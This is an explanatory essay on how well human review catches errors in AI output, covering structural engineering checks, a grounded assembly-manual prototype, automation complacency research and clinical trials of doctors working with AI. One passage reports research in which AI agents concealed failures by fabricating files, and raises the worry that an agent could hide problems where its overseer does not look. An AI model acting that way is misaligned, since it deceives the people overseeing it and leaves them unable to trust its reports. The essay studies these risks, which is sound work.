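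In the last step, someone who has not seen the AI's answer checks the work. British standards for major roads sort design checks into categories, and IStructE says that in the two strictest, the people, process and tools must all be independent. The designer has to record which language model she used, and the checker should not use the same model or any product built on it. Many company tools are built on the same few commercial models, so two products with different names can have the same weaknesses. IStructE also rejects using a language model as the independent checker. It does not tell the checker to avoid looking at the designer's figure, but a strict version of the view would require that, because someone who already has 30 kNm in mind may stop once she finds a way to reach it.

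Some official wording is looser. PEGNL requires members to verify AI output independently "using traditional methods or professional judgment", and that "or" would let an engineer read the beam calculation, find it reasonable and claim to have complied. IStructE's form for signing off calculations, the *Calculation model design and check certificate*, has a similar gap. The checker certifies that the data is accurate and complete, the methods are suitable and correctly applied, and the results match the inputs and expectations. These are the right things to certify, but a checker could sign after rereading the designer's pages without doing any calculations.

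### What makes the second route separate

A second calculation is independent only to the extent that it doesn't share the first one's possible sources of error. The checker should take the inputs from the drawings and the brief, not from the AI's restatement of them. She should use a different method, and different data and software where those could be at fault. She should also write down her result before she sees the AI's.

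She also needs to know in advance how close the two results must be and what to do if they differ. *TrussTutor-Bench* required two solutions to each problem to agree to within 10⁻⁴ for every bar, but a rough hand check might be 10% out and still be useful. When GPT-5 and the hand calculation disagreed in the STRUCTURE magazine trial, the engineers solved the problem by hand again with another method, since people make mistakes too. The Scottish institution's advice even bars hand calculators from final calculations because users might key in a wrong value.

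Simple probability shows why the shared parts matter so much. Let a be the chance that the AI's calculation goes wrong on its own, b the chance that the check does, and c the chance that something both rely on is wrong. The chance that an error gets through is at most

$$c + (1 - c)\,ab$$

Suppose an engineer checks a result by a second route, and each route has a 5% error rate. If the routes share nothing, an error gets through at most 0.25% of the time, because both routes must be wrong and their wrong answers must also match. If they share an input that is wrong in 1% of jobs, the figure rises to about 1.25%. Halving the second route's own error rate then lowers it only to about 1.12%, so the engineer would do better to spend her time on the shared input.

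CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures) collects voluntary reports of safety problems. Its *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) describes an engineer's report that an analysis program held wrong data for a steel section. Two people could analyse the same frame separately in that program and get the same wrong answer.

| What both routes share | Error that can survive | A way to separate them |
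|---|---|---|
| The beam formula | 30 kNm, however often someone repeats the arithmetic | Work from statics |
| The program's table of steel sections | A wrong section property | Use the manufacturer's table |
| The underlying language model | A mistake the model tends to repeat | Use a person and ordinary analysis software |
| The drawing of the supports | Ends that are built in, when the drawing has them free to turn | Inspect the building or ask the architect |

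### A prototype that limits what the model may write

Another way to apply the same thinking is to use the model for the wording and ordinary software for the engineering. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (D'Souza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 prototype that writes assembly manuals from computer-aided design (CAD) models.

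The software first turns the design into a structured record of the parts and how they fit together. An ordinary algorithm, not the language model (again Llama 3.3 70B), then works out the order of assembly. It repeatedly finds a part that doesn't have to wait for any other remaining part, adds it to the order and removes it from the list. If several parts are ready at once, it flags the choice for a person, and if the constraints contradict each other, it reports that no valid order exists.

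The model then writes one sentence per step from a record containing the step number, the parts' names, quantities, part numbers and materials, how the parts join, any tightening torque, and any safety warnings already attached to the step. The prompt requires it to copy names, quantities and torques exactly and to add nothing else. For the bolts, it received "M4 Hex Bolt", quantity 4, stainless steel A2 and a torque of 2.5 Nm. If the sentence mentioned a washer, a reviewer could see at once that the record has none. D'Souza and colleagues point out that the model can still break these rules because they are only prompts.

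The software then runs two automatic checks. The first looks for certain words in part names, so it flags a bolt with no specified torque and adds an electrical warning for a battery. The second sends each sentence to a model of the same family for review, the kind of shared tool IStructE warns about. A person can then edit sentences, change the order, and add or resolve flags. The software will not export the manual until the required flags are resolved.

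The test was a single run on a built-in assembly of six parts, so the software never had to read a real CAD file. D'Souza and colleagues inspected the output and found that the order matched the stored constraints and that the part names, quantities and torque were right in the steps they checked. They also found a mistake that the model-based review did not flag. The motor bracket, a piece of hardware that holds the motor, carried a warning to disconnect the power because its name contains the word "motor".

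The page with the wrong warning had already passed the human gate, since the software exports nothing until the flags are resolved. A needless warning on a bracket does little harm, and D'Souza and colleagues don't say whether the reviewer noticed it. But the gate only requires someone to clear the flags, not to compare each sentence with the record, although the design makes that comparison unusually easy.

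The prototype is effective against fabrication because every permitted fact has a place in the record, but it is much less effective against errors in the record itself. If the designer had stored 25 Nm instead of 2.5 Nm, the manual would have contained the wrong value. Running the software again with the same inputs would not help, because it stores the model's first response and returns it each time.

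### What a second route cannot settle

Lockhart (2026), in *Calculation models*, a guide published by IStructE, observes that structural failures often begin with reasonable assumptions, such as a boundary condition that nobody considered. For the 6 m beam, that condition could be how its ends are held. If the drawing is out of date and the builders cast the ends solidly into concrete walls, the moment at the walls is about 30 kNm, as the chatbot said, and the moment in the middle is only 15 kNm. The careful engineer who got 45 kNm by two methods assumed both times that the ends were free to rotate. If the beam is reinforced concrete, she may have put most of the steel at the bottom, even though the bending at the walls stretches the top.

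Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) distinguishes verification, which means checking whether a result is correct, from validation, which means checking whether it suits its purpose. Recalculation is a form of verification, but to validate the beam, someone has to find out what the building is really like.

Whether a recalculation repeats an error depends on where it starts. IStructE's *What we’re learning from CROSS* describes a concrete slab that cracked because it had less than half the reinforcement it needed. Livesey, in *Safety Report Examples*, appears to describe the same case. The wall standing on the slab was masonry, but the engineers had modelled it as concrete. A concrete wall joined to the slab would have helped to carry the load, which presumably explains why the software calculated so little reinforcement. Running that model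 in a second program would have repeated the mistake. A rough hand calculation from the drawings would probably have exposed it, because the engineer would have treated the wall as a weight on the slab. IStructE lists the lack of basic hand calculations and of any independent review of the model among the causes. CROSS relies on voluntary reports, so its cases can't establish how often such failures happen.

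Tests have a similar limit, because they cover only what someone thought to specify. One truss in *TrussTutor-Bench* has loads whose turning effects cancel out, so reversing their signs changes nothing. A program with that sign error would pass a test on that truss and fail on most others. Omissions are harder to catch. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a case from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, an engineer gives AI-generated plans a cursory review, and the client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local rules require. Recalculating every dimension would have fixed the alignment, but the engineer would have had to start from the regulations to find the missing features, much as a doctor starts from the allergy record.

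Independent checks also take time, and if an engineer has to redo all the work, the chatbot hasn't saved her any. This hardly matters for the beam, since the statics takes two minutes, but a full second model of a tower could take weeks. Engineers Europe reserves independent review for high-risk uses, such as those that influence design decisions or safety-critical elements, and accepts a basic review when AI has only tidied up the text.

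Some engineering judgements cannot be checked by a second method. Engineering New Zealand lists tasks that AI cannot replace, including deciding where to put a soak pit, which lets rainwater drain into the ground, and physically inspecting ageing structures. Two experienced engineers might choose different places for the pit, and both choices could be sound. If a chatbot agrees with one of them, that engineer has a second opinion, but the answer has not been independently reproduced, as a result of 45 kNm can be using statics. The British Columbia regulator tells engineers to ask, before they use AI, whether they can fully verify its output before a decision depends on it. On a strict version of the engineering view, if they cannot, they should make the judgement themselves. Some firms restrict AI further. The *AI assurance statement* of JNP Group, a British engineering consultancy, rules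 out AI for design decisions and final calculations, including those that an engineer could check by hand.

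## The case that human review is a weak safeguard

Clinical checklists and independent checks depend on people carrying them out as carefully on the hundredth draft as on the first. Sceptics doubt that people can keep this up, and say that years of monitoring a system can make people worse at spotting faults. Much of their evidence comes from control rooms and flight simulators and predates chatbots, so some of it may not apply to a doctor reading a draft.

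### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens to operators in industrial plants when computers take over routine control. Bainbridge, a psychologist, observed that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but leave people every task the designers don't know how to automate. Operators also have to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails.

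Stepping in takes skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has spent a few years only monitoring may be a beginner again, and she has to take over just when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge thought knowledge fades in the same way. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

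Something similar could happen with clinical notes. Writing hundreds of discharge summaries gives a doctor a sense of what tends to be left out, which a trainee who has only edited AI drafts may lack. According to an issue brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), people remember information better when they produce it than when they read it. Doctors who leave their notes to an AI scribe may therefore remember less about their patients. That would make omissions harder to catch, because a doctor who doesn't open the record has only her memory to compare with the draft.

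Keeping watch is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators log the readings was a classic way to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge wrote that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

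Bainbridge considered another problem more serious. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. She called this "an impossible task", because human judgement that wasn't good enough to make the decisions probably isn't good enough to check them.

Parts of this argument apply less well to AI text. A discharge summary doesn't change while the doctor reads it, so she can slow down or go back, which an operator watching a live process cannot do. Whether her task is impossible also depends on what she is checking. She doesn't need better judgement than the software to compare a dose with the medication record. If she asked a chatbot for a diagnosis because she couldn't work it out herself, she is much closer to the operator's position.

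Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the problem is too large to control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", which language models rarely do.

### How complacency develops

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments on automation complacency with 40 people. A technical report from the same laboratory, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), appears to describe the first experiment in more detail.

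Twenty-four adults did three jobs at once on a simulated flight display. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off, and watched four gauges for pointers that drifted off centre. Each ten-minute block had 16 of these gauge malfunctions. Software caught and corrected most of them, but when it missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

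The researchers divided people by how reliable the software was and whether its reliability changed.

| Software's reliability | Malfunctions it missed per block | How well people caught them |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high (87.5%) | 2 of 16 | Poorly throughout |
| Constant, low (56.25%) | 7 of 16 | Poorly throughout |
| Switching between the two every ten minutes | 2 or 7 of 16 | More than 80% caught after the fourth block |

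The groups with constant and variable software did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the variable group did significantly better in every later block. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still didn't catch up. Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they did all three jobs by hand, so the constant group had shown no lack of ability.

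Participants were told that the software was imperfect and that they should catch whatever it missed. They were also told to focus on the joystick and the fuel, which probably made the lapses worse. Doctors aren't told to focus on other tasks, but a full waiting room may have much the same effect.

The table shows that people's watchfulness depended on whether the software's reliability changed. People whose software missed seven malfunctions in each block were, on average, no more watchful than people whose software missed two. This only partly supports the common summary of this research, that people relax because a system is good, and the AHRQ brief's statement that poor monitoring is a particular problem with highly reliable systems. The researchers suggested that people form an early view of how the automation behaves and have no reason to revise it if that behaviour never changes. They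 thought the same could happen with software that was 99% reliable or better, but they did not test that.

The 1993 paper also reports that people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of the software's reliability. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on other work competing for attention.

Parasuraman and Manzey built this finding into a general account in their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. A person with several tasks has to divide her attention among them. Checking the automated task rarely reveals a problem, so she checks it less, which is reasonable up to a point. This usually does no harm, so the habit gets stronger. When the automation does fail, she isn't looking at the information that would have shown the failure.

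The review explains automation bias in a similar way. A person who accepts wrong advice has often paid too little attention to the evidence against it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias both affect experts as well as novices. They found that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias, which occurs in teams as well as individuals. If they are right, telling doctors to stay vigilant will achieve little, and requiring a second signature may help less than a hospital hopes. Most of the studies they reviewed used simulators, so trials with clinicians are a more direct test of how well people review AI text.

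### Rare errors are easier to miss

Research on visual search also suggests that human review is a weak safeguard. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed about 7% of the tools. When one image in a hundred contained a tool, they missed about 30%, because people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner.

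Serious errors in AI notes can be rarer than that. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues checked, about one sentence in 155 contained a major hallucination. The 30% figure doesn't apply here, because reading a note is a different task from searching a picture. But a doctor who has read a hundred accurate sentences has a similar reason to stop checking early.

This means that a more accurate AI can improve the final notes much less than it improves the drafts. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 10% of drafts and the reviewer misses 20% of those errors, so that 2% of the final notes contain one. A new model then makes serious errors in only 2% of drafts. If the reviewer now misses 70% of them because she rarely sees one, 1.4% of the final notes still contain an error. Serious errors have fallen by 30% in the notes that reach patients, compared with 80% in the drafts.

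Patients are still safer than they were at the start, though. If the model's error rate fell below 2%, that would be true even if nobody read the drafts. Complacency can cancel much of the benefit of a better system, but it leaves patients worse off only when the reviewer's attention falls faster than the error rate. The bigger danger is probably that the hospital keeps assuming its doctors catch 80% of errors.

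### What generative AI adds

Anyone who looks at a gauge can see when its pointer has drifted off centre, but a false sentence looks like a true one, so readers rely on other signs of quality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses two signs that mislead people.

Mitchell and her co-authors report that users took fluent style and the presence of citations as signals of accuracy. For the finding on style, they cite Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues' *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), which examined ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. For the finding on citations, they cite Ding, Facciani and colleagues' *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025).

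Clear explanations and citations are reasonable signs of reliability in human writing, because a colleague who explains a dosing rule clearly and gives a reference has usually read the reference. A language model can write both without having consulted anything. Programming answers differ from clinical notes, and doctors may be harder to impress in their own field. But the finding on citations matters for anyone who writes checklists, because users who check that "the answer cites its sources" are looking for the very thing that misleads people. The check protects them only if they open the source and find the statement in it.

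Experienced programmers also take shortcuts when they oversee AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps with little direction. In research cited by Mitchell and colleagues, they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Engineers could easily make the same mistaken assumption about a calculation tool that has passed its benchmark problems.

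### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues focus mainly on agents, and their argument starts from Bainbridge. The user of an agent wants to finish her own work, but she must also approve the agent's actions, judge whether each step is safe and foresee what could go wrong. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than she can read them. As it keeps asking for permission, she stops paying close attention to what she approves, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

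Another argument is that reviewers gradually lose the skills they would need to do better, though the evidence for this is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues cite a fairly relevant observational study, which reported a risk of deskilling among doctors who perform colonoscopies after they had used AI. They also cite self-reports of lost concentration and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but neither of these measures whether anyone got worse at finding errors in AI output.

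The last step involves training, because developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. A tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary that an alert user would have questioned. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training pushes the system towards more summaries like it, which make the next user less careful. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility but don't measure it. They also cite work in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, and worry that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide problems there.

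Mitchell and colleagues summarise all this as "oversight degrades the overseer", and answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for anyone to get used to them. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that these would help, but say that users seldom read explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or can anchor the reader to the AI's answer. The third is that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has shown this yet and that current rules require oversight anyway.

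The first reply is much weaker for a discharge summary than for an agent's actions. The doctor reviews a single page, which is more like a search result than a stream of actions, and she may well learn where her hospital's AI scribe tends to make mistakes. The paper applies better to healthcare when software starts to place orders or send messages and asks the doctor to approve each one.

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight, but they want developers and employers to design for the people who do it. They propose a long list of remedies, few of which anyone has tested on agents. They object to organisations that put a person in the loop and assume that is enough.

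### How a review requirement can protect a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use in making decisions. He found that the policies assume people can do this effectively, while the evidence suggests they cannot.

If Green is right, the oversight policies could do harm as well as fail to help. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can point to the official who has the final say, which makes the algorithm look acceptable without fixing its flaws and gives the public a false sense of security. The agency and the vendor can also avoid blame because a person approved the decision. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review before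 it starts using the algorithm.

The working conditions of these officials also make careful review harder. *Green*, a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025), quotes him as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument might apply to a hospital. Suppose doctors working without AI leave a serious error in 3 of every 100 discharge summaries, and 6 of every 100 drafts from a new AI tool contain one. The hospital buys the tool because it assumes its doctors will catch 80% of the tool's errors, which would leave 1.2 per 100. If they catch only 30%, 4.2 per 100 get through and patients are worse off than before. Review catches some errors, but the hospital would not have bought the tool without it.

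Whether review adds safety therefore depends on what would have happened without it. A reviewer who finds 30% of the errors is better than none if the hospital was going to use the tool anyway, but may have left patients less safe if the promise of review got the tool approved. Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test than the claim about attention, because testing it requires knowing what an agency would have done without the rule. The assumption about detection is easier to test, and a hospital could do so before it signs the contract.

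### When ticking becomes automatic

Sceptics argue that a checklist may not prevent inattention, even though it specifies exactly what to look at, because completing it is itself a routine task. They point out that Bainbridge's operators were also doing a routine task when they wrote down readings without taking them in.

A doctor who signs 20 discharge summaries a day with the five-item list from the pneumonia example makes 100 ticks a day. If one item in 50 turns up an error, 98 of those ticks only confirm that the draft was fine. After a few weeks she may tick "allergies" while reading the next line. Nothing warns her, because a skipped comparison leaves the same tick as one that found no difference. She would learn of a missed error only if the patient were harmed and someone traced the harm to the summary.

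Her managers can't tell whether she is still looking either, because their records would show every checklist completed even if she had stopped in March. This problem is especially likely with a do-then-confirm list. With a read-then-do list, she at least goes to the record before ticking each item, although she can open a page without reading it.

Precise wording in a checklist is of limited help. "Compare the dose, unit and frequency" tells a careful doctor what to do, but a doctor on her eighteenth summary can tick it as quickly as "reviewed". Bainbridge also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence when something unforeseen happens. A doctor who has learned to complete five comparisons may be less inclined to ask about the palpitations if none of the five mentions them.

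Independent calculation is less vulnerable to this criticism. An engineer can't get 45 kNm from statics without thinking about the beam, and working it out keeps her in practice. But if the chatbot has been right 50 times in a row, she may be tempted to skip the calculation.

### The reply to the sceptics

The laboratory experiments also offer the best answer to the sceptics, because they don't support a general claim that people can't monitor software. On the same kind of task, people detected faults poorly when they had two other jobs and very efficiently when they had none. People whose software varied in reliability did well even with the extra jobs. How well people monitor therefore depends a good deal on their workload, how the system behaves and how clearly its faults show on the display.

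Design can also make people too dismissive of warnings. People learn to ignore an alarm that keeps going off for no reason, so they would soon stop reading a checklist that queried every line of a note. Most of the remedies sceptics propose are changes to the design of the check, and researchers have tried several of them in experiments on AI advice.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to Bainbridge, objects to treating people mainly as a source of error. It argues that variability in human performance is an indispensable asset, and that few of the usual human-factors solutions would work without it. People notice things that no procedure mentions. For example, most of the doctors who worked from the emergency department draft with the invented splint removed it without needing a checklist item about splints.

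Sceptics can accept all of this and still question whether reviewers have such good conditions in practice. Hospitals buy AI scribes largely to save time, and doctors reviewing the drafts have other patients waiting, so their situation is closer to the simulator with three tasks than to the one with a single task.

Where reviewers can't have those conditions, the sceptics advise keeping errors out of the draft by other means or not using AI for that task. Devanand and colleagues exclude AI from the highest tier of their intensive care framework but rely on human checks for everything below it, so they and the sceptics differ mainly over when human checks are enough.

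## The case for matching scrutiny to the task

Overruling a correct AI diagnosis can harm a patient as much as accepting a wrong one, but sceptics of human review say much less about the first error than the second. In a 2026 NEJM AI article that also objects to a trial of automation bias, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that users should aim for calibrated reliance, not uniform suspicion. How closely a doctor should check an answer, and whether she should be free to change it, would then depend on how well she and the AI each perform that task.

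### Two questions and four zones

Their framework has two dimensions, which are relative accuracy (whether the person or the AI is right more often on the task) and whether the two make complementary errors. A doctor and a model that miss different diagnoses can in principle catch each other's errors, but combining them gains little if both miss the same unusual diagnoses, however good each of them is.

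The two dimensions give four zones. In the human-dominant zone, the person is more accurate and should decide, because the AI's input mostly risks misleading her. In the AI-dominant zone, the AI is more accurate, and the person is more likely to make its answer worse than to correct it. The other two zones take advantage of the fact that the person and the AI make different errors. Hybrid review combines their work on the same case. Disagreement resolution focuses effort on cases where their answers conflict, as in the STRUCTURE magazine trial of GPT-5.

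This can lead to quite different advice from the intensive care framework of Devanand and colleagues, which rules out routine use of AI for drug dosing. Under the four zones, dosing would count as AI-dominant if a model proved more accurate than doctors and doctors seldom caught its mistakes, and excluding the model would then leave patients worse off.

### What a check does to 100 cases

Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose the same 100 patients separately, with these (invented) results:

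| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 74 | 6 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 16 | 4 |

The AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the doctor in 80. If she always follows the AI, 90 patients get the right diagnosis. If she could tell who was right every time they disagreed, 96 would, because both are wrong in the other four cases. If she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, she would get the 74 cases they both had right and half of the 22 that only one of them had right, for a total of 74 + 11 = 85, which is five percentage points less accurate than not checking the AI at all.

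Real doctors do better than a coin, so it helps to separate the two things a reviewer has to get right. Let r be the share of the 16 cases in which she accepts the AI's correct answer, and s the share of the 6 cases in which she keeps her own. If she leaves the agreed answers alone, the number of correct diagnoses is

$$74 + 16r + 6s$$

Suppose she keeps her own answer in five of the six cases where only she is right, but overrules the AI in six of the 16 cases where only it is right. The total is then 74 + 10 + 5 = 89 correct answers, one fewer than if she had accepted every AI answer. A hospital that logged only the AI errors she corrected would count those five cases and miss the six errors she introduced.

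To beat the AI, the reviewer has to pick the right answer in more than 16 of the 22 disagreements, or about 73%. That is hard, because working alone she was right in only six of them. The required share rises as the AI improves, so a reviewer who improved results last year may worsen them this year even if her skill hasn't changed.

The argument for harm-matched checks depends on how serious each error is, which a count of correct cases leaves out. If each of the six mistakes that only the AI makes does three times as much harm as one of the doctor's, following the AI on the disputed cases would cause 18 units of harm. The doctor who finished with 89 correct would cause six units by overruling right answers and three by accepting one wrong answer. Her total is nine, so her review halves the harm even though it lowers accuracy.

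The example also assumes that she can check the AI's answer only against her own judgement. When she checks a dose in a draft discharge summary against the medication record, she is unlikely to replace a right dose with a wrong one unless the record is wrong or she misreads it. The five comparisons in the pneumonia example therefore carry little of this risk, but "Consider whether the diagnosis is plausible" carries a lot, because doctors who answer no may be rejecting a better diagnosis than their own.

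### The trials by Goh and colleagues

Two randomised trials with GPT-4 gave this view much of its early support. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 American doctors in late 2023 and gave them an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the doctors' suggested diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

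Goh and colleagues' second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested decisions about treatment and follow-up. In it, 92 doctors received five cases in which information arrived in stages, as it does in practice.

| Trial | Doctors per group | Without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (median score) | 25 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
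| Management (mean score) | 46 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

In the diagnosis trial, access to the model made no clear difference to scores. The adjusted gap was two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), and the model alone scored far higher than either group. In the management trial, access to the model raised doctors' scores by an adjusted 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2), to about the level of the model alone.

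The trial did not measure why the doctors fell short on diagnosis, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. They may have rejected correct suggestions, but that is one of several untested explanations. Another is the wording of the questions. The researchers refined the prompt they used for the model alone. The doctors had no training in prompting and could use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked, so some of them may never have seen the answer that scored 92%.

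The scores are marks on a rubric with partial credit, so they can't be put into the 100-case table, though people often quote them as the share of patients diagnosed correctly. The management rubric gave credit for right answers and deducted nothing for wrong ones, which favours longer answers. Adjusting for length cut the advantage of the doctors with GPT-4 to 3.7 points. A separate analysis found severe potential harm in 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it.

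The contrast between the trials also doesn't establish that AI helps with management but not with diagnosis. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review, the difference could come from the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way doctors used the chatbot. Both trials are now dated, because they tested a 2023 model and many of the doctors had barely used a chatbot.

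### Newer comparisons

A later trial, *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), reused the diagnosis cases and the scoring. It gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case, compare its view with the doctor's and criticise both. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%. Doctors who answered before seeing it averaged 75% at first and 82% after revising. The 75% is the comparison figure, but it does not come from a separate randomised group, so some of the gain could come from having another look at the case. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group.

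Good design therefore seems to have closed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues found in diagnosis, though the doctors still did not outperform the model. When doctors answered first and then consulted the AI, their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The same trial also bears on the framework's second dimension, because the AI tended to echo doctors' answers when they pasted them in with the case, even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them and 3% of the time when it wasn't. Echoing can turn errors that might have complemented each other into shared ones. A doctor who wants an independent opinion from a chatbot should probably withhold her own until it replies.

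Pooled results point in a similar direction but are very uncertain. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. In the two that scored diagnosis or management on a combined scale, AI help added 4.9 points on average, but the predicted range for a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the AI alone, people using AI did not always beat it. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 52 clinical studies and covers medical AI more broadly, found that AI can improve doctors' performance but that doctors and AI together rarely achieve full complementarity.

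Emanuel, Khosla and two co-authors make the most forceful statement of the AI-dominant case in an August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, people who step in to correct it are likely to make its results worse. Their argument relies partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, according to epocrates' summary of the essay, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Combining people and AI improved results when people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better, the same pattern as in the 100-case example.

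They also cite newer models. In a test on 377 complex cases, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first 60% of the time, while hospital doctors who tried some of the same cases did so 15.9% of the time. Such comparisons do not show whether the doctors were right on cases the AI got wrong. Nearly all the essay's evidence comes from written or simulated cases, and o3 has since been replaced. Two of the four authors have a commercial stake in autonomous care.

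The essay doesn't put every medical task in the same zone. It makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors and the two work best together. The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion more generally. Its chief executive told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

### Why doctors turn down good advice

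According to epocrates, algorithm aversion, the reluctance to follow a computer's advice, appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among people with a lot of expertise. *Calibrating Reliance* (Tontini, 2026) distinguishes misuse, in which automation bias leads doctors to rely on AI too much, from disuse, in which they stay anchored to their own first judgement and rely on AI too little.

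A warning can therefore push people the wrong way. "Be sceptical of AI output" should help a doctor who accepts everything, but a colleague who already overrules the AI too often will do so even more. In the 100-case example, making her more suspicious raises s but lowers r, with 16 right answers to lose and only six errors to catch. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the numbers in the table, which few hospitals have.

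### The trouble with finding the zone

To fill in the table, a hospital would have to run its doctors and the AI separately on the same past cases, with someone else deciding the right answers. Even 100 cases would be a small sample. If the doctors and the AI were equally accurate, chance alone would split 22 disagreements at least as unevenly as 16 to 6 about 5% of the time. The six cases in which only the doctor was right justify having her there, but the true rate of such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

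Published research is a poor substitute. *Large Language Model Evidence Gaps in Clinical Medicine* counted 4,609 clinical studies of language models from 2022 to 2025, of which 22.7% used real patient data and only 19 were prospective randomised trials. High exam scores do not necessarily carry over to practice, according to *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Performance also differs a good deal between products. In a study reported in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, GPT scored 88.0% on realistic healthcare scenarios and OpenEvidence, a chatbot made for doctors, scored 62.6%. The right zone for a task could therefore depend on which product a hospital buys.

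The answer can also change over time. *Assessment of Resident and AI Chatbot Performance on the University of Toronto Family Medicine Residency Progress Test* compared two OpenAI models with trainee family doctors, who averaged 56.9%. GPT-3.5 scored about the same, at 57.4%, but its successor GPT-4 scored 82.4%, higher than any of the 321 trainees. If a supplier updates the model behind a hospital's software, the hospital may not learn that its measurements are out of date. Doctors can change too. If relying on AI erodes their skills, as sceptics fear, a task could become AI-dominant without the AI improving.

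Even if an accurate, current table shows that the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctor cannot tell from it whether the AI is wrong about the patient in front of her. Suppose that 80 of the 100 patients have common conditions and 20 have unusual ones. The AI gets 78 of the common cases right but only 12 of the unusual ones, while the doctor gets 80% of each group right. The overall scores, 90 for the AI and 80 for the doctor, put the whole task in the AI-dominant zone, but she is the better judge of the unusual cases, with 16 right. If she followed the AI on the common cases and her own judgment on the rest, 78 + 16 = 94 patients would get the right diagnosis, close to the maximum of 96.

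To do that, she has to recognise an unusual case before she knows the diagnosis, and she will misread a rare disease that looks like a common one as easily as the software will. She needs some signal about the individual answer, and it has to be right more often than her own hunch. The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave doctors one kind of signal, a case-specific accuracy rating.

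## Whether checklists have reduced errors where they were tested

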